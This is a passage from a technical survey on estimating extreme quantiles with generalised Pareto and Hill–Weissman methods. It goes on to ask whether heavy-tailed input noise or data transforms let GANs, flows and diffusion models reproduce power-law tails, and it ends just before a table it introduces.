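Extrapolation works because excesses that follow a generalised Pareto distribution above one threshold also follow one above any higher threshold. If the excesses over u have scale σ and shape ξ, the excesses over a higher level v have the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The two parameters at u therefore determine the whole tail above it.

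### From a threshold to a quantile

To estimate a quantile, the analyst chooses a threshold u with k of the n observations above it and fits σ and ξ to the k excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. A new observation exceeds u with a probability of about k/n, so it exceeds u + y with a probability of about (k/n)·(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for the level gives the formula in the review by Engelke and colleagues:

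Q(p) = u + (σ/ξ)·((k/(np))^ξ − 1).

The alternative is to fit the generalised extreme value distribution to annual maxima. This needs only one number per year, but it leaves out the second-largest storm of a bad year, even if that storm was larger than any in most other years.

When ξ is positive, a simpler method is available. Far enough out, the ratio X/u of a large value to the threshold follows a pure Pareto distribution, and the logarithm of that ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ. Averaging the logarithms therefore estimates ξ. With X₁, …, X_k for the k largest values and u for the next largest, the Hill estimator is

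H = (1/k)·(log(X₁/u) + … + log(X_k/u)),

and the Weissman estimator uses it to extrapolate:

Q(p) = u·(k/(np))^H.

The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so the standard error of H is about ξ/√k. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k for a maximum likelihood fit of the generalised Pareto distribution. At ξ = 0.5 this is three times the standard error of H, so the fit needs nine times as many exceedances for the same precision. But the fit allows ξ to be zero or negative, and its estimate of ξ does not change when a constant is added to the data. The Hill estimate does change, so an insurer using it would get different values of ξ from the same claims before and after subtracting a fixed deductible.

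### A worked example

Suppose 50 of 1,000 observations exceed 10 and the Hill estimate of ξ is 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√50, or about 0.07, so a rough 95% interval for ξ is 0.36 to 0.64. With these values, the Weissman formula gives the following levels.

| Probability of exceeding the level | k/(np) | Estimated level | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 71 | 41 to 122 |
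| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 10 × 500^0.5 = 224 | 95 to 529 |
| 1 in a million | 50,000 | 2,236 | about 500 to 10,000 |

The intervals widen because ξ is an exponent. The logarithm of the estimated level is log u + H·log(k/(np)), so log(k/(np)), the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, multiplies any error in H. In this example, making the event ten times rarer multiplies the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end by 1.9. Bobbia and colleagues use this relationship to show that the relative error of the Weissman estimate tends to zero as the sample grows only if log(k/(np))/√k does too. This limits extrapolation, because p cannot become arbitrarily small for a given k.

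Because of the logarithm, extrapolation also requires relatively few observations if the power law is exact. With the same 5% of the data above the threshold, about 7,700 observations would give an interval for the one-in-a-million level as narrow, in relative terms, as the table's interval for the 1-in-1,000 level. Someone who relied on counting alone would need millions of observations to see even a few values that large.

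But the intervals account only for sampling error. Allouche and colleagues write the level as U(t) = t^ξ·L(t), where L changes more slowly than any power of t, and note that Weissman's formula leaves out any change in L beyond the threshold. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) states the consequence for a version of the formula adapted to incomplete data: the extrapolation is exact for a Pareto tail, but a nominal 95% interval has the right coverage only if the bias is negligible or the analyst corrects for it.

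*On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proposes wider intervals that allow for bias, with a rule of thumb that limits the allowance to 10% of ξ. In the worked example, 10% of ξ is 0.05. Simply extending the interval for ξ by 0.05 at each end would widen the interval for the 1-in-10,000 level from 95–529 to 69–722.

### Choosing the threshold

In *Radial Tail Repair* (2026), Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello split the error of a power-law tail fitted above a threshold into three parts: sampling error, bias in the Hill estimator, and the misfit from treating an approximate power law as exact. Lowering the threshold adds exceedances, which reduces the sampling error but increases the other two. Extrapolation multiplies both the sampling error and the Hill bias by a logarithmic factor.

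For example, suppose that P(X > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−2). This tail has ξ = 0.5, but it approaches a pure power law only gradually. The true 1-in-10,000 level is 198. The table shows typical results of the Hill and Weissman formulas for a sample of 1,000.

| Data used | k | Threshold | Typical estimate of ξ | Estimated 1-in-10,000 level | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 200 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 625 | 290 to 1,345 |
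| Top 5% | 50 | 6.9 | 0.59 | 271 | 98 to 749 |
| Top 1% | 10 | 18 | 0.54 | 213 | 46 to 981 |

The lowest threshold gives the most precise estimate in relative terms, but its interval misses the true level. The highest threshold gives an estimate close to the true level, but the upper end of its interval is 21 times the lower end. In theory, k should grow with the sample while the fraction k/n shrinks, but this does not determine which k to use for 1,000 observations.

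Analysts often look for a threshold above which the results stop changing. If the generalised Pareto distribution holds above u, estimates of ξ from all higher thresholds should agree apart from noise, and the average excess over a threshold should change linearly with the threshold. Plots of these quantities are hard to read because the estimates at different thresholds share most of their data. Belzile and Davison review over 40 more formal methods, and in their simulations no method was best in every case. They conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because the transition from the bulk of the data to the tail is gradual.

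They also used most of the methods to estimate the 100-year level from 3,311 daily rainfall totals, recorded in summers in Padova, Italy, between 1878 and 2016. The largest daily total of a summer has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding this level. Methods that fit the generalised Pareto distribution chose thresholds between 14 and 53 mm and gave levels between 108 and 125 mm. Methods mostly based on Hill's estimator gave levels between 48 and 348 mm. The lowest of these is clearly wrong, because about 45 of the recorded totals exceed 48 mm.

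The generalised Pareto fits agree closely on the 100-year level, but this offers limited reassurance about extrapolation, because a 100-year level is hardly an extrapolation from 139 summers. One fit has ξ = 0.08 and gives a 100-year level of 110 mm, while another has ξ = 0.24 and gives 125 mm. At the 10,000-year level, the same fits give about 220 mm and 400 mm.

A standard interval is calculated with the threshold fixed, so it leaves out this disagreement. Murphy and Tawn (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, choose the threshold automatically and include the uncertainty of that choice in the uncertainty of the estimated quantiles.

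### How the extrapolation can fail

The limit theorems do not determine how high a threshold has to be. For Gaussian data the limit is ξ = 0, but Belzile and Davison note that convergence is so slow that ξ is negative in practice. They cite Smith's 1987 result that a threshold-dependent ξ can fit better than the limit. This ξ is the derivative of P(X > x)/f(x) at the threshold, where f is the density. For a Gaussian it is −0.20 at the 95% quantile and still −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level.

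For a lognormal distribution, which also has a limit of zero, the same formula gives ξ = 0.28 at the 95% quantile and 0.16 at the one-in-a-million level. This is why a lognormal sample can look like a power law with α around 4. Extrapolating from the 95% quantile with ξ = 0.28 overestimates the 1-in-10,000 level by 16% and the one-in-a-million level by 60%, and the error keeps growing farther into the tail.

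A much larger error can occur if a different mechanism produces the most extreme values. Suppose ordinary claims exceed x with probability x^(−4), and a rare kind of claim adds 0.001/x to that probability. In a sample of 1,000, the 50 largest claims include on average 0.5 claims of the rare kind, and about 60% of samples have none among them. An analyst with such a sample would estimate α = 4 and put the one-in-a-million claim at about 32, when the true value is about 1,000. The theorem still holds, with ξ = 1, but the rare kind dominates only above 10, a level that one claim in 5,000 exceeds, and changing the threshold cannot correct the estimate if the sample contains no claims of the rare kind.

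Extrapolation is also difficult when a quantity has a physical limit. *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) estimates shape parameters that imply an upper bound on the maximum temperature for each day of the year. Such a bound is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With a threshold of 35 °C and a scale of 2 °C, the bound is 45 °C if ξ = −0.2 and 55 °C if ξ = −0.1. A power law fitted to a quantity with a real limit, such as an insurer's loss on a building, gives impossible values if extrapolated far enough.

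Real extremes also tend to arrive in clusters, such as several hot days in a row. The extremal index θ measures this clustering and equals one divided by the average cluster size far out in the tail. Suppose each day has a 1 in 3,650 chance of exceeding some level. If the days were independent, about 9.5% of years would contain an exceedance. If exceedances came in clusters of four, about 2.5% of years would.

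Clustering also reduces the information in the data. If each cluster of four counted as a single observation, the 50 exceedances in the worked example would amount to about 12 observations, and the interval for the 1-in-10,000 level would widen to roughly 40–1,250. The traditional remedy is to keep only the largest value in each cluster. *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series* (2025) instead estimates the extremal index separately from the parameters of the generalised extreme value distribution and uses both for extrapolation.

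If conditions change over time, there is no single tail to estimate. Belzile and Davison describe two common responses: analysing periods such as seasons separately, or letting the threshold depend on time or other variables. Climate studies often let the parameters depend on global mean temperature. This requires a second extrapolation, because the analyst has to assume that the relationship holds at temperatures not yet recorded.

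### Help for short records

With few observations, much of the variation in estimates of ξ is noise. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (Britto and Bean, 2026) cites a study of annual rainfall maxima from 15,137 stations around the world, in which the estimates ranged from −0.59 to 0.76. After adjusting for record length, that study estimated that the underlying values had a mean of 0.114 and a standard deviation of only 0.045.

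Britto and Bean study the weight of snow that roofs must withstand. Across US weather stations, the median standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ was 0.14. Raising ξ by only 0.05 increased the required design load by 37% in Denver and 39% in Washington, DC. At about 7% of stations, the estimate of ξ was beyond ±0.5, which they treat as unrealistic.

Their remedy is an informative prior, a distribution chosen before the analysis to give more weight to plausible values of ξ. Martins and Stedinger introduced a well-known one for floods and other hydrological extremes in 2000. In the sign convention used here, it is a beta distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.12. Britto and Bean use a mean of about 0.125 where snow is light and lower it smoothly towards 0.02 where snow builds up all winter, because a total over many storms should have a lighter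 tail than a single storm.

A prior on ξ can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that, in the worked example, evidence from similar data suggests ξ = 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Combining this with the Hill estimate of 0.5 gives about 0.43, and the 1-in-10,000 level falls from 224 to 148. Its interval narrows to 73 to 299, which is an improvement only if the prior is right.

In simulations with 15 to 50 observations, Britto and Bean's method had a smaller typical error than the usual estimators, but its estimates were somewhat biased towards the prior. The true values in these simulations were −0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, all within the range that is most likely under the prior. When an estimate falls outside −0.1 to 0.23, the method repeats the analysis with a very narrow prior just inside that range, so it cannot detect a site with an unusually heavy tail.

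Pooling draws on other sites instead. If several rain gauges or insurance portfolios share the same ξ, an analyst can average their Hill estimates and keep a separate threshold for each. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, derive the best weights for this average and a test of whether the sites really have the same ξ. Their theory allows for dependence between sites, which matters because one storm can hit many gauges. With samples of equal size and equal numbers of exceedances, the correlation between two sites' Hill estimates is the probability, far out in the tail, that one site is extreme when the other is. (How several variables become extreme together is the subject of a later section.)

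Pooling ten sites like the one in the worked example, all with an estimated ξ of 0.5, narrows the interval for the 1-in-10,000 level from 95–529 to 170–294 if the sites are independent. If half of the exceedances at any two sites coincide, the interval narrows only to 118–424. *Accounting for Climate Change in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) warns that the usual way of fitting a shared shape parameter, multiplying the sites' likelihoods together, assumes independence. Pooling dependent sites this way would therefore give an interval that is too narrow.

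Pooling sites with different tails can bias the estimates. *Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies* (2023) tests which locations are similar enough to include. Cautious tests rarely reject a location, so they produce large pools, which give estimates with little variance but more risk of bias. When many locations differ from the one of interest, the study recommends tests that reject more readily. A compromise is to give each site its own ξ but pull the estimates towards each other. In *Functional and variables selection in extreme value models* (2023), a model of river floods that did this gave narrower intervals than separate fits for each station.

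Pooling cannot remove a bias that all the sites share. If every site had the tail (1 + x/2)^(−2) and the analyst used the top 20% of the data, the average estimate of ξ over a hundred independent sites would be very close to 0.73, although the true value is 0.5.

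## Does heavy-tailed input noise solve the problem?

Extreme value theory gives an estimate of the tail but does not generate data. Designers can combine it with a generator by changing the input noise. A Lipschitz network cannot turn Gaussian noise into a power law, so they can start from noise with the data's estimated tail index and train the network to learn the rest of the distribution.

### Why the network keeps the index

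In the earlier example, turning Gaussian noise into a Pareto variable with α = 2 required a map whose slope grows without limit. If the noise is itself Pareto with α = 2, the exact map is a straight line.

More generally, suppose the network's output beyond some point is wz + b, with a positive slope w. If the noise has tail index α, then for large x

P(wZ + b > x) = P(Z > (x − b)/w) ≈ w^α · P(Z > x).

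The output has the same α as the noise, and training only has to find the right scale. An error in the scale does not get worse further into the tail. If w is 20% too large and α = 2, the generator exceeds every high level about 44% too often. Huster and colleagues prove more generally that when a ReLU network is fed with generalised Pareto noise, the tail of its output has the same shape parameter ξ as the noise, unless the output has an upper limit.

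For the same reason, the network cannot correct for a wrong noise index far out in the tail. Suppose the data have ξ = 0.5, the noise has ξ = 0.6, and the network is accurate up to the 99.9% quantile. The one-in-a-million value, which is a thousand times rarer, should be about 32 times as large as that quantile, but the generator makes it about 63 times as large. With noise of ξ = 0.4, it would be only 16 times as large. In the previous section's example, 50 exceedances gave a 95% interval for ξ of 0.36 to 0.64, and that uncertainty carries over to the generator.

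### Pareto GAN

Huster and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Pareto GAN. They estimate ξ from the training data, draw a uniform number U, and feed the generator Z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ, which follows a generalised Pareto distribution.

They also had to change the loss. They train with the energy distance,

2·E d(X, Y) − E d(X, X′) − E d(Y, Y′),

where X and X′ are independent real values, Y and Y′ are independent generated values, and d is the distance between two points. With ordinary distance, these averages are infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and the gradients from small batches never settle. Huster and colleagues therefore use |x − y|^(1/γ), which has a finite mean if γ is larger than ξ. A bounded distance such as |x − y|/(1 + |x − y|) would also keep the loss finite, but it hardly distinguishes large errors from very large ones. For points 10,000 apart its slope is about 10⁻⁸,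 compared with 0.005 for the square root of the distance.

The first tests used four single-variable datasets, including the times between keystrokes and daily views of Wikipedia articles. Huster and colleagues trained on less than 10% of each dataset and kept most of the rest for testing, so the test data could contain values well beyond the training range. They measured the area between the real and generated tails on logarithmic scales. For keystrokes, the area was 21 for Pareto GAN, 41 for a GAN that exponentiates its output, and 60 for a GAN with Gaussian noise. For Wikipedia views, the areas were 4.5, 9.5 and 8.6, in the same order. Pareto GAN matched the tail best on all four datasets and was generally as accurate as the others in the bulk. It also stayed accurate with smaller networks, possibly because it did not need to use capacity to turn Gaussian noise into a power law.

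Real variables often have different tail indices. To handle this, Pareto GAN gives all the noise ξ = 1. It then raises the absolute value of each output variable j to the power ξ_j, the shape parameter estimated for that variable, and keeps the variable's sign. To test this, Huster and colleagues generated data with 1,000 variables that depended on 100 hidden ones, with ξ between 0.5 and 3. They trained on 10,000 points and compared a million generated points with a million new ones.

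| Generator | Average area between real and generated tails |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 132 |
| Gaussian noise, exponentiated output | 216 |
| Pareto GAN, ordinary distance | 197 |
| Pareto GAN, root distance | 28 |

Heavy-tailed noise with the ordinary loss did worse than Gaussian noise. The variables that Huster and colleagues inspected often had an upper or lower limit, which the theorem allows, so the network had blocked one of the two tails. Even the best result, an area of 28, is far from exact. If the areas use natural logarithms, the generated quantiles were off by a factor of about eight on average, with each tenfold step in rarity weighted equally. However, with ξ as high as 3, the quantiles themselves range over many orders of magnitude.

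In *Robust training of implicit generative models for multivariate and heavy-tailed distributions*, de Frutos, Vázquez and colleagues (2024) keep the generalised Pareto noise but replace the loss with one based on ranks. They draw K values from the generator and count how many lie below a real value. If the two distributions match, every count from 0 to K is equally likely, by the same symmetry as in the 1/(n+1) benchmark. The loss measures how far the observed counts are from uniform. It stays finite for any tail, and de Frutos and colleagues report more accurate tails than with Gaussian noise or adversarial training. But a real value above all K generated values gets the same rank however large it is, so the loss gives little information about sizes in the far tail, and the generator still depends on the noise for those.

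### Normalizing flows with Student-t noise

A normalizing flow can learn the tail index of its noise along with the network, because its training objective is a density that depends on that index. Jaini and colleagues call such models tail-adaptive flows. The Student-t distribution suits these models because its number of degrees of freedom, ν, is its tail index.

Heavier-tailed noise also makes training less sensitive to outliers. If the flow maps an observation to a noise value of 100, the negative log-density of that value is about 5,000 under a standard Gaussian but only about 17 under a Student-t distribution with ν = 3. With Gaussian noise, one such observation could dominate a training step.

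However, the likelihood contains little information about the far tail, so a learned ν mostly reflects the bulk of the data. The Student-t distribution may fit the bulk well for reasons unrelated to the tail.

With several variables, one shared ν would tend to give every output the same tail index. The anisotropic flows of Liang and colleagues give each noise variable its own ν. This works only if the network doesn't mix the heavy-tailed and light-tailed variables, because a sum has the heaviest tail among its terms. Suppose an output should follow a Pareto distribution with α = 4, but the network adds 0.01 times a Pareto variable with α = 1.5. The unwanted term dominates above about 16, which the output should exceed only once in 63,000 draws. Pareto GAN avoids this problem by setting each output's index after the network has mixed the noise.

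### Diffusion with Student-t or stable noise

A diffusion model also adds noise to its training data, so changing the noise changes what the network has to learn. Two methods from 2025 change the noise in different ways.

Pandey, Pathak and colleagues introduced t-EDM, which replaces the Gaussian noise in EDM, a standard diffusion design, with multivariate Student-t noise. Multiplying a Gaussian vector by a single random scale produces this noise, so when the scale is large, all entries tend to be large together. The method requires a finite variance, so the degrees of freedom ν must exceed 2. The same group's t-Flow is the flow-matching version.

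Shariatian, Simsekli and Durmus introduced DLPM (denoising Lévy probabilistic models), which adds α-stable noise at every step. A sum of independent α-stable variables is again α-stable, so the total noise after many steps has a known form, as it does for Gaussian noise. The noise is Gaussian when the index α is 2, its maximum, and has a power-law tail and infinite variance when α is smaller. DLPM's noise therefore can't match the tail of stock returns, which have an index near 4, because it is either Gaussian or much heavier-tailed than the data. To make training manageable, DLPM treats the stable noise as Gaussian noise with a random scale. Once the scale is fixed, the training target follows from the usual Gaussian calculation.

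Heavy-tailed noise makes it harder to tell whether an extreme value comes from the data or from the noise. Suppose the data are Pareto with α = 3 and minimum 1, and the noise has a scale of 1. With Gaussian noise, a very large noisy value almost certainly comes from a large data value. With Student-t noise of ν = 3, a large data value is the cause only about 48% of the time, and the clean value is then close to the noisy one. The rest of the time the noise is the cause, and the clean value is typical of the data. The best estimate under squared error is about halfway between these two values, which is wrong in almost every case, and the network has to learn this average from a few widely scattered examples.

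With heavy-tailed noise, the ideal denoiser for a finite sample still cannot leave the training range, because under squared error its estimate is a weighted average of training points. For the training values 10, 12 and 40, a noisy value of 100 and a noise scale of 5, the estimate is 40 with Gaussian noise and 31 with Student-t noise of ν = 3. The Student-t estimate is lower because noise large enough to move 10 or 12 to 100 is more plausible. A diffusion model with heavy-tailed noise can therefore extrapolate only if its network does not match the ideal denoiser.

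### Random clocks

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks*, cover Gaussian, Student-t and α-stable noise with one method. For each sample, they draw a "clock", a random path that never decreases, and the area under the path determines the variance of the noise. The noise is Gaussian for any given clock, but its scale varies from clock to clock, which produces the heavy tail. A fixed clock gives ordinary flow matching, and other choices of clock give α-stable noise or Student-t noise with any ν, including values below 2.

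Training is the same as in ordinary flow matching, except that the network also receives a short numerical summary of the clock, which indicates how widely the noise is spread for that sample. Without this summary, the average squared error can be infinite. For a fixed clock, the inner average is an ordinary Gaussian one, but the theorem still requires the average over all clocks to be finite.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on maps of vertically integrated liquid, the total liquid water in a column of air, which is high in severe storms. They compared the generated values with held-out data on three measures, and each of the six heavy-tailed settings beat Gaussian noise on all three. For example, the error in the tail's cumulative distribution fell from 0.42 to between 0.03 and 0.21.

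These results do not show which index is best. Among the α-stable settings, the error in kurtosis was smallest at α = 1.6, in skewness at 1.7 and in the tail distribution at 1.8. The kurtosis error was 0.04 at 1.6, 0.47 at 1.7 and 0.06 at 1.8, which looks more like random variation than a trend. If the generated values had the same tail index as the input noise, their true kurtosis would be infinite at all these settings, so sample kurtosis is a poor guide. Yang and colleagues chose the indices from a short list instead of estimating them from the data.

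They also compared the methods on a long-tailed version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, in which some classes are rare. They scored the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. With 100 network evaluations per image, random clocks scored 15.9 at the best setting and 19.3 with Gaussian noise. The corresponding scores for DLPM were 18.2 and 22.3, and t-Flow scored 19.1. With 500 evaluations, DLPM caught up with random clocks. Most of the gain for random clocks came from the noise, since in the reported comparisons giving the network information about the clock improved FID by only about half a point. These scores don't measure how well the methods generate values beyond the training range, because pixel values are bounded and the long tail here refers to rare classes.

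### A heavy-tailed start for an ordinary diffusion model

Fassina and colleagues keep Gaussian noise throughout the diffusion process and change only the starting distribution. They want to remove the mismatch between a Gaussian start and the noisiest training data, which are still heavy-tailed. They add a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the data, then train a normalizing flow with Student-t noise on the result. To generate samples, they draw from this flow and remove the noise with an ordinary diffusion model.

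The added noise makes the flow's task easier by blurring separate clusters into one. Fassina and colleagues choose the smallest amount of noise that leaves a single peak along each of many random directions. Drawing fresh noise for each pass through the training data gave a more accurate flow than reusing the same noise.

Their theorem bounds the final error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by the sum of the errors from the starting distribution, the learned denoiser, and taking finite steps. It applies to any data distribution if the sampler stops at a small positive noise level. With a Gaussian start, the starting error is infinite when the data have infinite variance, which for a power law means α of 2 or less. For lighter power-law tails it is finite, but the Gaussian still doesn't match the true starting distribution.

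The main test used a two-dimensional mixture of four Student-t distributions with ν = 3. For the lowest of three starting noise levels, the error in the bulk was 0.074 with a Gaussian start and 0.012 with the learned start. Starting from real data with noise added gave an error of 0.011, and the flow on its own, trained on clean data, gave 0.015. The learned start improves the bulk because a Gaussian start puts too little probability in the tail and therefore too much in the bulk. The learned start also brought the tail much closer to the true one.

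This was a favourable case because the flow's noise had the same tail index as the data, which a user would not know in practice. The comparison also stopped at the 99.99% quantile. With 10,000 training points, about one value lies above that quantile, so the test only just reached the edge of the training range. Fassina and colleagues leave open whether the denoiser can be learned accurately in other heavy-tailed settings, including those with many variables.

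### A better start but harder training

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, question whether matching the noise to the data improves the result. They compare DLPM with a Gaussian diffusion model by splitting each model's error into two parts. The initialization error arises because generation starts from a distribution that differs from that of the fully noised data. The training error comes from the network's limited capacity and the finite sample. They measure both in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

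Up to constants, their upper bounds are

Gaussian diffusion: T^(−1/2) + training error,

DLPM: e^(−cT) + T × training error per step.

T is the length of the noising process in both bounds, and in the DLPM bound it is also the number of steps. A longer process makes DLPM's initialization error shrink exponentially, but the training error builds up over more steps. The best T for DLPM therefore grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

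Cherkaoui and colleagues show that errors can add up in this way by constructing a chain in which every step permanently sends a share ε of the samples to the wrong place. After T steps, the misplaced share is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is 12% for an error of 0.1% per step and 128 steps. A real sampler may do better because later steps can correct earlier mistakes.

Cherkaoui and colleagues stress that these bounds do not show which model has the smaller error. DLPM's exponential term comes from a noise schedule that shrinks the original data towards zero, not from its heavy tails. The Gaussian model in the theory only adds noise, but other Gaussian models also shrink the data, including the diffusion models in the paper's experiments. The Gaussian bound also describes a continuous process, so it leaves out the error from taking finite steps.

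The bounds are also very loose in high dimensions. With 150 variables and a smoothness parameter of 2 in both formulas, increasing the training set from one point to 25,000 lowers the DLPM rate by about 12% and the Gaussian rate by less than 0.5%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So the bounds cannot explain differences between models trained on samples of that size. Total variation is also a weak measure of tail accuracy, since a model that never produces the top 0.1% of values can have an error of only 0.001.

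### The benchmark

The experiments are stronger evidence. Cherkaoui and colleagues trained DLPM, t-EDM, Gaussian flow matching and an ordinary diffusion model, which they ran with random and with deterministic steps. They tested them on two synthetic datasets and on real data for hourly precipitation in 150 eastern and 150 western US cities and for the sizes of US wildfires.

Their main measure is the tail-coverage error. For each variable, they take a level from the reference data, compute how often generated and reference values exceed it, and take the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. The error is the average over all variables. If a variable's generated values exceed the level twice or half as often as its reference values, the result for that variable is 0.69.

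| Data | Variables | Training points | Rarest level tested | Expected training values above it, per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic sets | 150 | 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 |
| Precipitation, east and west | 150 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Wildfire size | 1 | 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 |

Only the synthetic tests reach levels beyond which fewer than one training value is expected. The other tests measure how well the models learn the tail within the training range.

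To separate the effect of training from that of the noise, Cherkaoui and colleagues ran t-EDM and DLPM with every network parameter set to zero. They kept the sampler, the noise schedule and the fixed rescaling around the network unchanged. This zero-network control still produces heavy-tailed output, although it has learned nothing from the data.

On both synthetic datasets, the trained t-EDM had almost the same tail-coverage error as its control, so its tail came mainly from the noise and the sampler. On precipitation in the east, training changed t-EDM's tail but did not necessarily improve it. DLPM differed clearly from its control but still had a poor tail on the synthetic data. It did much better on precipitation in the east.

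The Gaussian models were competitive on all datasets up to the 99% quantile. On the synthetic data, they did even better at more extreme levels such as the 99.99% quantile. This is consistent with the Lipschitz theorem, which allows a steep enough network to follow a power law over a finite range. Gaussian flow matching also fitted the distribution as a whole notably well. The controls fitted the whole distribution poorly, so a good tail-coverage error alone does not prove that a model has learned the data.

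Heavy-tailed noise worked better on the wildfire data. With a single variable and as many training points as in the synthetic tests, both t-EDM and DLPM clearly improved on their controls and reproduced much of the tail. Cherkaoui and colleagues take this as a sign that the trouble in 150 dimensions comes at least partly from too little data. A separate experiment on α-stable data supports this. With up to 1,000 training points, the Gaussian diffusion model fitted the overall distribution better than DLPM in 5, 30 and 50 dimensions. With 10,000 points, DLPM was better in 5 and 30 dimensions but not in 50. These figures are averages over five runs and do not measure the tail separately.

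### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Each main model had only one final training run, and Cherkaoui and colleagues observed that DLPM's results can vary more from run to run. The networks for numerical data were also small, with four layers of 240 units, and larger ones might change how the methods rank.

The settings may have favoured the Gaussian models. Cherkaoui and colleagues tuned both the learning rate and the maximum noise level for the Gaussian models, but only the learning rate for DLPM and t-EDM. The synthetic data also had heavier tails (α = 1.7) than the noise used in DLPM (α = 1.8) or t-EDM (ν = 2.2), and t-EDM cannot use a ν below 2. If two pure power laws with indices 1.7 and 2.2 agree at the 90% quantile, the lighter one exceeds the heavier one's 1-in-100,000 level about 15 times less often. With an index of 1.8 instead of 2.2, the factor is only 1.7. The mismatch could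 therefore explain much of any shortfall in t-EDM's far tail, but not a large error in DLPM's.

The zero-network result is also less surprising for one of the synthetic datasets, which has the same distribution in every direction and no structure apart from its tail, so rescaled heavy-tailed noise already resembles it. The similarity between t-EDM and its control is more informative on the other dataset, a mixture of 16 clusters.

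Cherkaoui and colleagues also tested the models on CIFAR-100 photographs with some classes made rare. They compared how often confidently recognised images of the rare classes appeared in the generated and real sets. The ordinary diffusion model with random steps reached 56% of the real rate, DLPM 11% and t-EDM 6%. The real set contained only 71 such images, so these percentages correspond to 40, 8 and 4 images. Yang and colleagues found that DLPM did better than its Gaussian version, but they used FID, different photographs and different networks. Neither result concerns heavy-tailed values.

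Cherkaoui and colleagues also repeated a tail experiment from the original DLPM paper, using both their own code and the original code. They could not reproduce the reported ranking of the methods, which casts some doubt on the earlier evidence. When no more data can be collected, they suggest correcting the generation process of a trained Gaussian model, for example by changing the starting distribution or guiding the sampling steps, though they say this is still unproven.

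### A tail that is too heavy

Heavy-tailed noise can also make the generated tails too heavy. In *E4GEN*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the Student-t diffusion method of Pandey and colleagues with a light-tailed diffusion model for time series. They fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to block maxima from the real and generated series. The fitted shape parameter was larger for the heavy-tailed model's series than for the real data, and smaller for the light-tailed model's series.

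This is expected if the noise has a heavier tail than the data. A network whose output keeps growing linearly preserves the noise's tail index, even when that index is wrong for the data. The network can avoid an overly heavy tail only if its output flattens out. Student-t noise is too heavy-tailed for any quantity with an exponential tail or a physical limit.

On temperature data, where the extremes were cold spells, the heavy-tailed model matched the peaks better than the light-tailed one, with an error of 0.37 compared with 0.43. But it was less accurate on the durations of cold spells and on their number, which was off by 3,115 compared with 2,587. In an artificial example, the most common type of event made up 60% of the extremes in the data but 80% of those from the heavy-tailed model, and rarer types appeared less often than in the data. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing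 method, and they report the comparison of shape parameters only as fitted curves.

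## Can the tail be supplied by transforming the data?

Heavy-tailed noise sends extreme values through the network. The alternative is to compress the training data until their tails are light, train an ordinary generator on the compressed values, and apply the inverse transform to its output. The network then never handles extreme values, because the inverse transform restores the tail afterwards.

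Hickling and Prangle (2025), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, argue for supplying the tail by transforming the data because networks train poorly on heavy-tailed inputs. They trained a small ReLU network on 5,000 examples to predict one of its 50 inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the best possible mean squared error is 1. The median test error was 1.08 for nearly Gaussian inputs, 1.27 for Student-t inputs with α = 2, and 56 for α = 1. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some test inputs are so large that even a tiny error in the learned slope produces a huge squared error.

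### The exponential of a light tail

The simplest transform is the logarithm. If the generator produces Y on the log scale, the final value e^Y exceeds x exactly when Y exceeds log x. Suppose first that Y is exponential with rate α. Then

P(e^Y > x) = P(Y > log x) = e^(−α·log x) = x^(−α),

which is exactly a Pareto tail with index α. Now suppose that Y is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Apart from a slowly changing factor,

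P(e^Y > x) ≈ exp(−(log x)²/(2s²)) = x^(−log x/(2s²)).

A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law because its exponent grows with x. Exponentiating the output therefore gives a power law only if the tail on the log scale is already exponential, and the rate of that exponential becomes the tail index.

A Lipschitz network fed Gaussian noise cannot produce an exponential tail, so exponentiating its output still gives a tail lighter than any power law. This may be why the GAN with exponentiated output did worse than Pareto GAN in the tests by Huster and colleagues. Pachebat argues that an exponential applied outside the learned network avoids the Lipschitz limit, partly because the score of the log data is bounded. But in flow matching on exponentially distributed data, the ideal velocity at time t has a slope of about 1/t in the far tail, which grows without bound as t approaches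 zero, the noise end. A Lipschitz network can match this velocity only over a finite range.

Taking the logarithm helps a great deal over that range. In the earlier example, a network learned the exact map from Gaussian noise z to a Pareto variable with α = 2 for z up to 3, then continued in a straight line. Between z = 3 and z = 5, the slope of the exact map grows about a hundredfold, but on the log scale it rises only from 1.6 to 2.6. The table compares straight-line continuations on the original and log scales. For each value a generator produces, it also shows how many times more often the Pareto variable exceeds that value than the generator does.

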